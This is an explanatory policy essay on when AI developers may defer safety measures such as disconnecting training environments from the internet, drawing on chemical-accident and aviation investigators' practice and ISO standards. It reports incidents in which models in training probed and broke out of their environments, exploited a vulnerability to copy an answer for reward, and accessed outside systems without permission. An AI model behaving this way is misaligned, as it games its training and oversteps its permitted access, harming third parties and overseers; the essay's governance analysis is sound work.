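# Deferring AI safety measures until a new training run or deployment, and how regulators can define the trigger

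## What does it mean to defer a safety measure until a trigger?

A deferred safety measure is a step to reduce risk, which an organisation has agreed to take only once a stated event, the trigger, occurs. Regulators of chemical plants, aircraft and air pollution have decades of experience with such conditional duties. In AI, the usual triggers are a new release, a large change to an existing model, or a new training run. A training run is a planned course of computation that changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

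Suppose an investigator looks into an incident at a company, Developer A, where a model in training reached outside computers it had no permission to access. The investigator recommends that Developer A cut its training environments off from the internet "before its next frontier training run". A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developer A agrees, but replies that no such run is planned and asks the investigator to close the matter, which would mean recording a reason and no longer tracking the recommendation.

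Developer A is fictional but closely resembles a real case. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had resumed training its most advanced models and would keep them off the internet during training until it felt its safeguards were adequate. The investigator is further from current practice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has asked companies to log incidents of this sort and examine the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

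### Done, refused, deferred, not applicable

Developer A's letter runs together answers that an investigator has to keep apart, because they leave very different things in place.

| Answer | Internet connection today | When a frontier run starts | What remains for the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Cut | Stays cut | Checking that the cut is complete and lasts |
| Refused | In place | In place | A disagreement on the record |
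| Deferred | In place | Must be gone before the start | Watching for the run, then checking the cut |
| Not applicable | No training environments left to connect | No run can start | Checking that this is still true |

Developer A has deferred the measure, since it agrees to it but leaves the connection up. The measure would be inapplicable, as in the bottom row of the table, only if something had removed the hazard, for example if Developer A had sold its computing clusters and given up training models. "No such run is planned" describes only the company's current plans, which it can change at any time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, makes a similar distinction. Its *FAQ Categories* illustrates "No Longer Applicable" with a facility that was destroyed and never rebuilt.

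A refusal is in one respect easier to deal with than a loose deferral, because everyone knows the safety measure has been rejected. The investigator can publish the refusal, argue against it, or take it to a regulator. A deferral looks like success, but it leaves the measure unimplemented, as a refusal would, at least until the trigger occurs.

Deciding when a measure is done also needs care. After its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models in training might reach the internet, but it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. When it later had AI agents attack its training environments, they found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, Business Standard reported. If Developer A had done the same and reported the measure complete after the first step, it would have been wrong, perhaps in good faith.

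Governments can also accept advice without yet acting on it. In November 2026, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty, and that it only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting incidents, without setting a reporting rule or a start date.

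### Where a trigger can sit

The start of a frontier training run is one of several stages to which a regulator or developer could tie a safety measure. Some risk already exists at each of the stages below.

- Planning: no new model exists, but the developer settles the layout of its data centres and training environments, and a layout that depends on the internet is expensive to undo.
- Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, on general data: the weights exist, so someone can steal them.
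- Reinforcement learning (RL), later training that rewards a model for results on tasks: the model acts through code and tools, and can learn that breaking out of its environment pays.
- Testing: evaluators may switch safeguards off in order to measure what the model can do, so a model that escapes does so without them.
- Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it: the model may have access to the company's own sensitive systems and networks.
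- External deployment, which makes the model available to people outside: users can talk it out of its restrictions and put it to harmful use.
- Later updates: more training or better tools can carry the model past the abilities that its developer assessed.

Several incidents in 2026 belong in the middle of this list. During one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and in some cases the training rewarded them for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received its reward. In June, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and the company apologised in *How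 we will do better for Australia* (2026). The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during routine tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally.

A measure due at external deployment would have come too late for all three. Developer A's trigger could also miss a repeat of the Hugging Face case. Testing an existing model doesn't change its weights, so it isn't a training run, and a company could test a dangerous model in a connected environment for months without starting the new run that would trigger the measure.

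Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no product launch marks it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted internal deployment and frontier RL runs as its highest-risk work because both can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Still, it reported that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

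Developers update their models constantly, and nobody wants a full assessment for every update, so the question is how large an update should require one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The paper's illustrative case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the computation used in pretraining. Once the developer has used up the margin, it must prepare a new case. The example model took 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to pretrain, so the limit for further training is 10^25. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how to define a big update in measurable terms.

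### Who can hold Developer A to it

The phrase "before its next frontier training run" would mean the same thing in a statute, an investigator's report or a company's blog post, but it would be far more binding in some of these than in others.

A regulator or court can enforce a binding rule with penalties or an order to stop. Binding rules on training frontier models are patchy. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the institute has no guarantee that it will see new models before release, or that a company will act when their assessments differ. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an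 AI Safety and Security*, the MPs want a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training and testing, and safeguards that apply during development as well as at deployment. These proposals are not yet law. In Australia, the government has proposed mandatory standards under a new AI safety regulator, and a parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations of its own. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that these recommendations do not themselves change the law.

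A recommendation is advice from a body that has looked into the matter. The CSB issues no fines or citations. It makes recommendations to companies, regulators, trade associations and others, and under CSB's *Revised Board Order 022 Recommendations Program*, its board votes on the status of each one and whether to close it. Nobody can enforce the advice itself, but a regulator can turn it into a rule, and an investigator can say publicly that the recipient has not acted. Other officials may be able to compel answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported. Such a subpoena can reveal what happened, but it does not require anyone to act, for example by disconnecting a training cluster.

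A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer chooses to make and that, at first, only the developer enforces. The best-known form in AI is the if-then commitment, which says that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if they are not ready. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says companies can adopt these commitments now and regulators could later enforce them. Until that happens, the developer both sets the trigger and decides whether it has occurred. According to the Society for Computers & Law, British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

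Developer A agreed with the investigator's recommendation and so made a voluntary commitment, but neither the recommendation nor the commitment is a rule. If the company starts its next training run with the connection up, the investigator can only point that out.

### Why deferral can be reasonable

The most obvious reason to defer a safety measure is that it costs money and slows research. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the stricter security it introduced in the summer of 2026, and estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted that the safety gain justified the burden for one company acting alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα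 μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his view and also cites an OpenAI security engineer, who described thousands of researchers building, changing and testing training environments that draw on many outside resources. If-then commitments are also meant to limit such burdens, and the Carnegie Endowment wants to spare developers difficult and costly protections for models that do not pose the risk in question.

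I would be a mistake to treat cost as decisive for Developer A, though.

If the company really has no training run planned, its training environments are idle or nearly so, and disconnecting them will never be easier than it is now. Building the offline replacement that researchers will need is harder, and the company has a more reasonable case for delaying that work, since it may not yet know what the next run will require.

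The second reason to defer a measure is that a developer may know more later. OpenAI found that one long-running model often kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment where earlier models would have stopped. The company argues that it can use what it learns from limited deployment to strengthen safeguards before widening access. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues argue that very specific commitments may suit future systems badly, because developers understand those systems poorly and safeguards change fast. I think this supports deferring the details of a measure more than deferring the measure itself.

 

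Some measures can only go into a new system. If a developer improves its training rewards to discourage unsafe shortcuts, the improvement reaches only the models it trains afterwards, so the measure has to wait for the next run. Developer A, by contrast, could disconnect a training environment this week.

### What can go wrong in the meantime

The present risk continues while the measure is deferred. Developer A's environments stay connected, and the company can continue any work in them short of a "frontier training run", including tests of the model that caused the incident. How much this matters depends on how much work the company still does there, which it doesn't tell the investigator in its letter.

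A developer might also describe its next run as research, as an extension of the previous run, or as too small to count as frontier, in which case the trigger might not apply. This need not be bad faith, because developers routinely draw such distinctions. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it treated RL on its latest models intended for deployment, its largest planned frontier RL run, and smaller-scale training differently. A measure tied to just one of those descriptions would not have covered the other work. Vague wording causes similar trouble when a developer wants to lift a measure. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like.

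A deferred measure can also be forgotten. Staff leave, and when a promise has no date attached, nobody has a reason to check on it on any particular day. The CSB had a similar problem with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the U.S. regulator of workplace safety. The CSB judged OSHA's responses to several recommendations unacceptable but kept the recommendations open because OSHA had said that it might consider action in the future. EHS Today's *Chemical Safety Board Calls OSHA Response to Process Safety Recommendations Unacceptable* reported that, in some cases, many years had passed without a definitive answer.

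In that case the investigator was at least still tracking the matter, but an investigator may stop doing so once it closes a recommendation. *Board Action Report* (Lyon, 2024) records that in June 2024 the CSB's board dropped its five-year report on whether recipients were still adhering to closed recommendations. If the investigator closes Developer A's file now, on the basis of a run that nobody has planned, it will have no routine reason to ask about the internet connection when the company does plan one.

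## How do accident investigators close recommendations that depend on future activity?

Developer A wants its investigator to close a recommendation because the company has no frontier training run planned. Accident investigators in older industries have faced similar situations. The CSB's record is especially useful because the agency publishes its rules for closing recommendations and its reasons in each case. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026) reports a total of 1,035 CSB recommendations in May 2026, of which 116 were still open.

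### How the CSB closes a recommendation

The rules are in the CSB's *Board Order 022*, which the board adopted in 2001 and last revised in June 2024. An older version, last amended in January 2015, is still on the agency's website and is stricter in some places.

The process begins with a letter asking a single recipient for a plan, an estimated timeframe and a contact person. Staff compare the recipient's reply with the purpose of the recommendation and can ask for more documents. After receiving everything they need, they have 270 days to write an evaluation that proposes a status for the recommendation. The board then votes, either in a public meeting or in writing. Lyon's record of a vote in July 2026 lists only two board members.

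| Status | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open – Awaiting Response or Evaluation | The recipient has not given a substantive answer, or the CSB has not finished assessing it |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans an action that would meet the objective, and has supplied a written timetable |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient has not answered within 270 days, or disagrees, but the board thinks it may still come round |
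| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternative Action | The recipient has met all or most of the objectives in another way, or someone else has carried out the measure |
| Closed – Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient has done more than the board asked |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient has refused, stayed silent or taken too long, and the board has given up on persuading it |
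| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Later events mean that the measure no longer applies, or it depended on another recommendation that the board closed without anyone carrying it out |
| Closed – Reconsidered/Superseded | The recipient rejects the recommendation for reasons that the board accepts, or a better recommendation replaces it |

A deferred measure normally belongs under "Open – Acceptable Response". The recipient doesn't need to have acted yet, but it must have a plan that would work and a written timetable for it. If the recipient falls behind, the CSB expects it to report the delay promptly.

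"Closed – No Longer Applicable" is for measures that later events have made pointless. The CSB's examples are a destroyed plant and a company that went out of business. An owner might still rebuild a destroyed plant, so even here the board has to make some guess about the future, but it does so after the plant is gone.

While a recommendation is open, CSB staff must contact the recipient at least once a year. If the recipient hasn't replied after 90 days, staff send a reminder, and after 270 days they propose rating the response unacceptable. After three years with that rating, staff review the recommendation. They can keep it open if the recipient is making progress or has compelling reasons for needing longer, but if the recipient could have finished by then, they propose closing it as unacceptable. They carry out a similar review of any recommendation still open five years after the CSB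 issued it. For urgent recommendations, such as those about an imminent hazard, the CSB asks for a reply within 30 days and downgrades the rating to unacceptable if the recipient hasn't carried out the measure within six months.

The longer deadlines lead to reviews but don't force an outcome. Under the 2015 text, a recommendation could stay open beyond five years only in rare instances and with the board's approval. If it was waiting for a new law or regulation, the CSB had to document that the process was progressing. The 2024 text requires only "justifiable circumstances". A May 2014 recommendation that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write guidance on safer plant design was still marked "Awaiting Response or Evaluation" in the CSB's online list more than ten years later.

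Closing a recommendation ends the monitoring, according to the CSB's answers to common questions. It also reduces the agency's influence. If a later investigation finds the same problem at the same company, the board can publicly reiterate an open recommendation, but the order doesn't provide for reiterating a closed one. The board can also improve an "unacceptable" rating if the recipient later complies, but the order has no procedure for reviving a "No Longer Applicable" recommendation when the activity starts again.

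### The plant that never restarted

The closest case to Developer A's involves a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. In November 2014, the plant released nearly 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and four workers died. In September 2015, with production shut down, the CSB issued interim recommendations. In three of them, it called on DuPont to look for a safer building design (such as an open structure), fix the ventilation, and make sure that pressure relief systems discharged somewhere safe, all "prior to resuming" production in its insecticide unit. Two more concerned hazard reviews and the involvement of workers.

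CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018) records that DuPont at first agreed and gave a timeframe. DuPont later decided not to reopen the plant. AgroPages' *DuPont will not reopen US insecticide plant* (2016) carried a company statement that market conditions had changed during the shutdown and no longer supported a restart. In July 2016, DuPont told the CSB that it was preparing to dismantle the units permanently.

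This was much firmer than Developer A's "no such run is planned". DuPont had publicly announced a decision, given a commercial reason for it, and begun arranging to take the buildings down.

The board knew about the plan when it voted in August 2016 on a sixth recommendation, which asked DuPont to publish information about the accident and the restart. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* for that vote, the board closed this recommendation as "Acceptable Action" because DuPont had put the material online. The other five stayed open. In January 2018 DuPont reported that it had finished removing the buildings and equipment, and in March the board closed all five as "No Longer Applicable", citing DuPont's decision not to restart the unit and the unit's removal. A parallel recommendation to the workers' unions also became moot. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*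 (2018), the unions agreed that they no longer needed to work with DuPont on the measures because the company had shut and dismantled the unit.

The five recommendations stayed open for about 20 months after DuPont told the CSB it would not resume production. The board didn't explain the wait, and it never said that an announcement alone would have been insufficient to close them. Perhaps nobody called a vote sooner. Keeping the recommendations open took very little effort, and if DuPont had changed its mind again, the conditions for restarting would already have been in place.

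DuPont's deferral was also safer than Developer A's, because its trigger covered the hazardous activity. The accident could hardly happen again unless the unit resumed production, and resuming production made the measures due. Developer A's trigger leaves out testing and smaller-scale training.

We found no case where the CSB closed a recommendation based only on a statement that nothing was planned, but one may exist among its more than a thousand recommendations.

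### A promise with a date

A company that intends to act can get an acceptable rating before anyone has confirmed that the work is done, provided it says when it will finish. In May 2017, combustible dust exploded at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin, killing five employees and injuring 14 more. In December 2023, the CSB made nine recommendations to the company, including some on dust control, explosion venting and protective clothing.

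Didion gave no substantive response. In March 2025, as Lyon recorded, the CSB rated all nine recommendations "Open – Unacceptable Response". In August it publicly criticised the company. Chemical Processing's *CSB Says Didion Milling Has Not Implemented Safety Fixes* (2025) reported that the CSB had received no documents showing progress, despite repeated letters and phone calls.

Within weeks Didion told the CSB that it had either carried out the recommendations or intended to, and promised to finish them all and send the evidence by 30 September 2025. On 6 September the board moved all nine to "Open – Acceptable Response". The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) says that the agency had not yet determined whether Didion had done the work and would decide that from the documents.

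CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2025) shows that the board closed the first recommendation on 19 September, after Didion had developed a dust management policy with outside help. According to Lyon, the board closed the second in June 2026 and the third in August, after a hazard analysis covering every building that handled combustible dust. These are the dates of the board's votes, so we can't tell from them whether Didion met its own deadline. AIHA (2026), an association for workplace health specialists, reported the CSB's view that Didion had cooperated since August 2025. Three recommendations to OSHA from the same investigation were still open, including one for a combustible dust standard, which the CSB first called for in 2006.

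The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism helped. The date was useful either way, because on 1 October 2025 CSB staff could check whether the documents had arrived without arguing about whether some event had occurred.

### Measures that wait for someone else

Sometimes the trigger is outside the recipient's control. In April 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killing seven workers. The CSB issued several interdependent recommendations in response, and its handling of them is less reassuring.

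One recommendation asked the EPA to change its accident-prevention rule so that companies would have to consider inherently safer designs, which remove a hazard instead of guarding against it, at set moments such as before building a new process. A second, numbered 2010-08-I-WA-2, asked the EPA to use its existing powers under the Clean Air Act to enforce the use of the same kind of analysis until the first recommendation was in effect.

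The board closed the second recommendation, the temporary measure, as "No Longer Applicable" in January 2017, before the new rule took effect. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on the decision gives two reasons: the EPA had shown that it already used its powers in this way, and it had taken steps towards including safer technology in its rule. The board closed the first recommendation only in March 2025, based on a different rule that the EPA had issued the year before. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), most of that rule's new requirements were due to take effect in March 2027. The board therefore closed the temporary measure eight years before it accepted a permanent one, and ten years before most of the permanent one was due to apply.

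The label "No Longer Applicable" is also odd, because if the EPA was already enforcing safer design, the measure still applied and the EPA was complying with it. "Acceptable Action" would have been more accurate, or perhaps "Reconsidered", which covers concerns that someone had dealt with before the accident. The EPA may well have continued its enforcement throughout those eight years, but the CSB had given up its yearly check, and a later reader could wrongly conclude from the label that there was nothing left to check.

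The other case concerns the heat exchanger's steel, which hot, high-pressure hydrogen had damaged. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes technical standards for the industry, to revise its standard to prohibit carbon steel above a stated temperature and hydrogen pressure. It also asked Tesoro to help with the revision and then plan how to meet the new requirements. API published a revised standard in February 2016 without the prohibition, and that July the CSB closed its recommendation to API, rating the response unacceptable.

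In January 2017 the board closed its recommendation to Tesoro as "No Longer Applicable" because it was "contingent upon action by API", according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Tesoro had by then updated its own procedures to reflect API's changes. But Tesoro, like API, relied on inspectors to find the damage, which is difficult, instead of requiring steel that resists it. The danger that had led to the recommendation therefore remained, although the chosen way of dealing with it was no longer available.

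At the time, this stretched the definition, which mentioned only later events such as the destruction of a plant. The 2024 revision made the practice official, and the board may now use "No Longer Applicable" for a recommendation that depends on another one that it closed without anyone carrying it out. This is fair to the recipient, since no company can adopt requirements that don't exist, but the label can now mean either that the hazard has gone or that a third party declined to act. If an AI developer promised to adopt certain safeguards "once the standards body publishes them", and the body never published them, an investigator following the CSB's practice could close the file with the developer's systems unchanged.

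### Aircraft recorders and the existing fleet

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, sorts its recommendations in much the same way. Its *status definitions*, in a version archived in 2008, class a recommendation as no longer applicable when events have overtaken it, for example when new technology or regulation has removed the reason for it. This is somewhat broader than the CSB's examples of plants and companies that no longer exist, but it also refers to something that has already happened. If a recipient convinces the NTSB that a measure would be ineffective or would create other problems, the recommendation gets a separate status, "Reconsidered".

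The NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disagreed over whether airliners already in use should get cockpit voice recorders that keep more sound. American rules required recorders to keep only the last two hours, so they often recorded over conversations that investigators needed. In 2018, the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for both newly built airliners and those already flying. In December 2023, the FAA proposed requiring them only for new aircraft, largely because of the cost of refitting existing ones.

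Under that proposal, the trigger was the manufacture of an aircraft. An airliner built shortly before the rule took effect could have flown with a two-hour recorder until it retired, perhaps decades later. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and its recorder overwrote the cockpit audio before investigators could retrieve it. Congress sided with the NTSB in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, which extended the requirement to existing airliners and gave operators until 2030 to refit them.

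The FAA's concern about cost was reasonable, because fitting a recorder on the production line is cheaper than replacing one in service. Congress addressed it by giving operators several years to replace the recorders on existing aircraft. The deadline for those aircraft is a calendar date, so it applies whether or not an airline buys a new plane.

### How each scheme would treat Developer A

Under *Board Order 022*, Developer A's letter would not justify "Closed – No Longer Applicable", because no later event has removed the hazard. The 2024 addition would not justify that status either, because it concerns measures that depend on another recommendation, and a training run is not a recommendation.

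A statement of intention seems to count for something, since the board cited DuPont's decision not to restart as one of its two reasons for closing the La Porte recommendations. But DuPont had backed that decision by demolishing the unit, which made it very expensive to reverse, and Developer A has done nothing comparable.

"Open – Acceptable Response" is a closer fit, because Developer A agrees with the measure and has said it will act before the next frontier run. But the next run has no date, so "before the next run" is hardly a timetable. The CSB's recommendations to DuPont had a similar condition, "prior to resuming", and DuPont still supplied a timeframe for the work. Developer A could likewise promise to cut the connection by a set date, such as 31 March, or before the next frontier run if that comes sooner. Like Didion in September 2025, it would then have a rating that depends on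 a dated promise, and an investigator who can check the result.

Without a date, the letter doesn't clearly fit any of the CSB's categories. The board rates a response unacceptable when the recipient disagrees or fails to answer, and Developer A has done neither. Staff would most likely ask for a timetable and leave the recommendation at "Awaiting Response or Evaluation" in the meantime. If 270 days passed without a timetable, staff could reasonably argue that Developer A had never given a substantive answer, and propose the unacceptable rating.

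The CSB's pace would be too slow for AI, though, because a developer could plan, start and finish a training run between two yearly contacts. The faster track for urgent recommendations would help, since it has a six-month limit, but Developer A could argue that it hadn't failed to act because the measure's trigger hadn't occurred yet. To avoid that argument, the investigator would have to recommend cutting the connection now.

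The NTSB's 2008 definitions lead to the same result more directly, because they depend on whether the reason for a recommendation still exists. If a new law banned internet-connected training and Developer A complied, the NTSB could say that events had overtaken the recommendation. As things stand, the connection that made the incident possible still exists, and so does the reason for the recommendation.

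## When can a developer fairly say that a measure does not apply yet?

Companies that want a certificate for their information security or their management of AI must decide which of dozens of safety measures apply to them. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the rules for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets them for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish both standards. Each standard has an annex of common measures, called controls, and requires a Statement of Applicability, in which the company lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls.

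### What a company may exclude

*Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of ISO/IEC 27001, requires a company's statement of applicability to list the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the company has implemented them, and the reasons for excluding any control in the annex. A company should therefore list a control it needs but hasn't installed as necessary and not implemented, and exclude only controls it doesn't need.

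*The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, from Australia's employment department (DEWR), likewise uses "not applicable" for controls that are irrelevant to a business and that the business will not implement. *Statement of Applicability* (2025), from the security company Sophos, has one column for whether a control applies and another for whether the company has implemented it. It lists 92 controls as applicable and one as not applicable.

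*Making the SoA an Information Security Governance Tool* (Gnana, 2017) gives an example of each situation. A subsidiary whose headquarters deals with all its suppliers may exclude the controls on supplier relationships. Another company screens its own recruits properly but never checks whether its suppliers screen subcontractors. The screening control still applies to this company. Gnana scores it as 60% met and gives the company a list of improvements and a deadline.

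ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies more room to exclude a control. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) offers two examples of grounds for exclusion, which are that a risk assessment finds the control unnecessary or that no outside rule requires it. Because these are only examples, the standard doesn't expressly forbid "not yet" as a reason, but neither example fits a control that the company agrees it needs. The statement of applicability also doesn't have to record whether the company has implemented each control, so a postponed one is harder to spot. The company must still implement the operational controls it has chosen and carry out its plan for treating risks. It can therefore say that a necessary control is not yet in place, but that is a poor reason to exclude the control.

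Some controls in the AI standard have a trigger built in. One calls for the company to document a deployment plan and meet the appropriate requirements before deployment. A developer with nothing to deploy complies without excluding the control. Both standards also require new risk assessments at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur". If Developer A counted a frontier training run as a significant change, it could reassess its risks as soon as its staff proposed the run, before any computation started.

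### What an auditor checks

According to SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), a practitioner's analysis, certification auditors use the statement to confirm that the company has assessed its risks, chosen suitable controls, and clearly intends to deal with unacceptable risks, even if some controls are unfinished. They also test a sample of the supposedly finished controls. DEWR similarly tells companies to expect an auditor to walk around checking that controls are in place as described.

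An excluded control probably faces a less demanding audit than an included one, because the auditor has nothing to test and has to judge the written reason instead. DEWR's *Documenting your ISMS self-assessment* requires an "appropriate justification" for every control marked as not applicable. The IIA's *Topical Requirements Application Guidance* asks internal auditors to document why a requirement doesn't apply, given the risk's nature, context or root cause. "We have no project planned" might count as context, but only if the risk depends on the project.

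The bigger weakness is that management decides which controls are necessary. IsecT's *Custom controls* (2025) calls the annex to ISO/IEC 27001 a reminder and notes that a company can be certified without adopting the annex's controls. So a certificate is better evidence that a company followed a process than that it judged its risks correctly.

A company that wants to delay a control can accept the risk, which is more honest than calling the control inapplicable. SecAware's *Unnecessary controls* (2023) notes that management can knowingly accept a risk for a time, such as the risk that quantum computers will make today's encryption obsolete. Under both standards, someone with authority must approve the risks that remain. Developer A could list disconnection from the internet as necessary but not implemented, and have a named executive accept the risk until a stated date.

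Having an executive accept the risk works best when the company itself would bear the loss. Developer A's executive would also be accepting a risk for the owners of the next outside computers that a model breaks into, without anyone having asked them.

### Four questions

Since the standards leave so much to the company's judgement, an investigator needs a separate test of whether a measure can wait:

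1. Does the hazard exist only once the trigger occurs?
2. Can the developer finish the measure between notice of the trigger and the trigger itself?
3. Could anyone reverse the harm that might happen before the trigger?
4. Can an outsider see the trigger occur?

A developer can fairly say that a measure does not apply yet only if the hazard does not exist yet. If the hazard already exists, the measure applies, and the developer is asking for a deferral. The other questions help decide whether to grant one, and on what terms.

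One test is whether the hazard exists. Under an example if-then commitment from the Carnegie Endowment, a developer whose model could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If a developer's models are far from having this ability, both protections can wait.

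The measures don't become necessary at the same time, though. The storage protection is needed as soon as such a model exists, because waiting until release would leave the weights exposed. The developer also might not notice the ability immediately, so the Carnegie Endowment expects developers will probably have to pause when they see warning signs, before a model reaches the threshold.

**Whether there is time.** Suppose a security upgrade takes 26 weeks, and Developer A's managers tell the security team about a new run two weeks before its planned start on 1 October 2027. The upgrade will be ready on 17 March 2028, 24 weeks after the planned start, and until then the run must either wait or go ahead unprotected. By October the company may have reserved the chips and told investors about the model, so it will be under strong pressure to go ahead.

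To be ready for 1 October, the team would have to start by 2 April, and even then it would finish on time only if the 26-week estimate is right and the upgrade works the first time. OpenAI's first round of disconnections was not enough, so a sensible schedule includes time to attack the finished system and repair it.

Developer A could shorten the gap by doing the slow parts now, such as designing the upgrade and buying equipment, until only two weeks of work remain. It could also prepare a cruder substitute. Unplugging an environment completely might take a day, and researchers could put up with the inconvenience until the upgrade was ready. The Carnegie Endowment hopes that if-then commitments will help developers plan which protections they need by when, but such a plan is of little use without lead times. Products already on sale also take time to change, which is one reason for lawmakers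 to allow a transition period, as the EU does for older AI models.

The case for deferring a measure depends partly on whether anyone could reverse the harm. If a model under test corrupts an internal database, the company can restore a backup. If someone steals the model's weights, the company can't reverse the theft, because the thief can keep copies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that anyone who has the weights may also be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A break-in at another company is only partly reversible, because the victim can change its passwords and rebuild its machines but can't make leaked data secret again.

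Waiting to learn more is reasonable when mistakes are easy to repair. If they aren't, the developer may discover that it needed the measure only after it has suffered a loss or harmed someone else.

A developer's claim that a measure does not apply yet is easier to check if outsiders can see the trigger. Workers and neighbours would probably have noticed if DuPont had restarted its plant in La Porte, and a product launch is also easy to see. But a training run happens in a data centre that may be busy anyway, and an outsider can't easily tell a frontier run from a large experiment or ordinary use of existing models. If outsiders can't see the trigger, the investigator depends on the developer to report it. A backstop date, on which the measure falls due even if the trigger has not occurred, reduces that dependence.

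### What waiting costs

A simple calculation can show when the cost of a measure justifies a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $10 million and there is a 40% chance that no new run ever happens. If Developer A waits a year to find out, it has a 40% chance of avoiding the cost, so waiting saves $4 million in expectation.

The company's existing work also carries some risk during that year. If there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $10 million. If the measure would halve that expected loss, waiting costs $5 million, which is more than it saves, and the company should act now. If the chance is only 0.2%, waiting costs $1 million, which is less than it saves, and the company can defend a deferral.

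| Chance of a $1 billion loss within a year | Expected loss | Cost of waiting a year | Expected saving from waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $5 million | $4 million | Act now |
| 0.8% | $8 million | $4 million | $4 million | No difference |
| 0.2% | $2 million | $1 million | $4 million | Deferral can be defended |

The answer changes at a risk of 0.8%, and nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 0.8% from 0.5% or 2%. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how often models escape their environments, but almost none of how often an escape would cost a billion dollars. Developer A also supplies most of the inputs, including the estimated chance that it will never train another frontier model. An investigator should ask how far each figure would have to move before the answer changed.

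The calculation also covers only one year. The company can save the $10 million only once, but the hazard recurs every year the work continues. Even at 0.2% a year, four years of waiting cost $4 million, as much as the company expected to save. A deferral that made sense in its first year can become a bad one even if the facts don't change, which is a good reason to set a backstop date.

Several other things are missing:

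- Developer A would keep the $4 million, but other people might bear much of the $1 billion loss. A company that counted only its own losses would wait too often.
- A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected cost. Most people would want more protection against the second, which no company could pay for.
- If the run does go ahead, a late start on the measure could delay it by months or leave it unprotected.
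- Waiting has benefits beyond the $4 million. The measure may become cheaper or better, and the company earns interest on the money in the meantime.

### Acting before the knowledge is complete

There is still a serious case for waiting. AI systems change quickly, so a rule imposed too early can force developers to pay for protections that don't fit the systems they end up using. For example, Developer A could spend 26 weeks securing a network layout that its researchers then abandon.

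Karnofsky (2024) accepts much of this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*. He warns that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and systems that don't exist yet have no past incidents to count.

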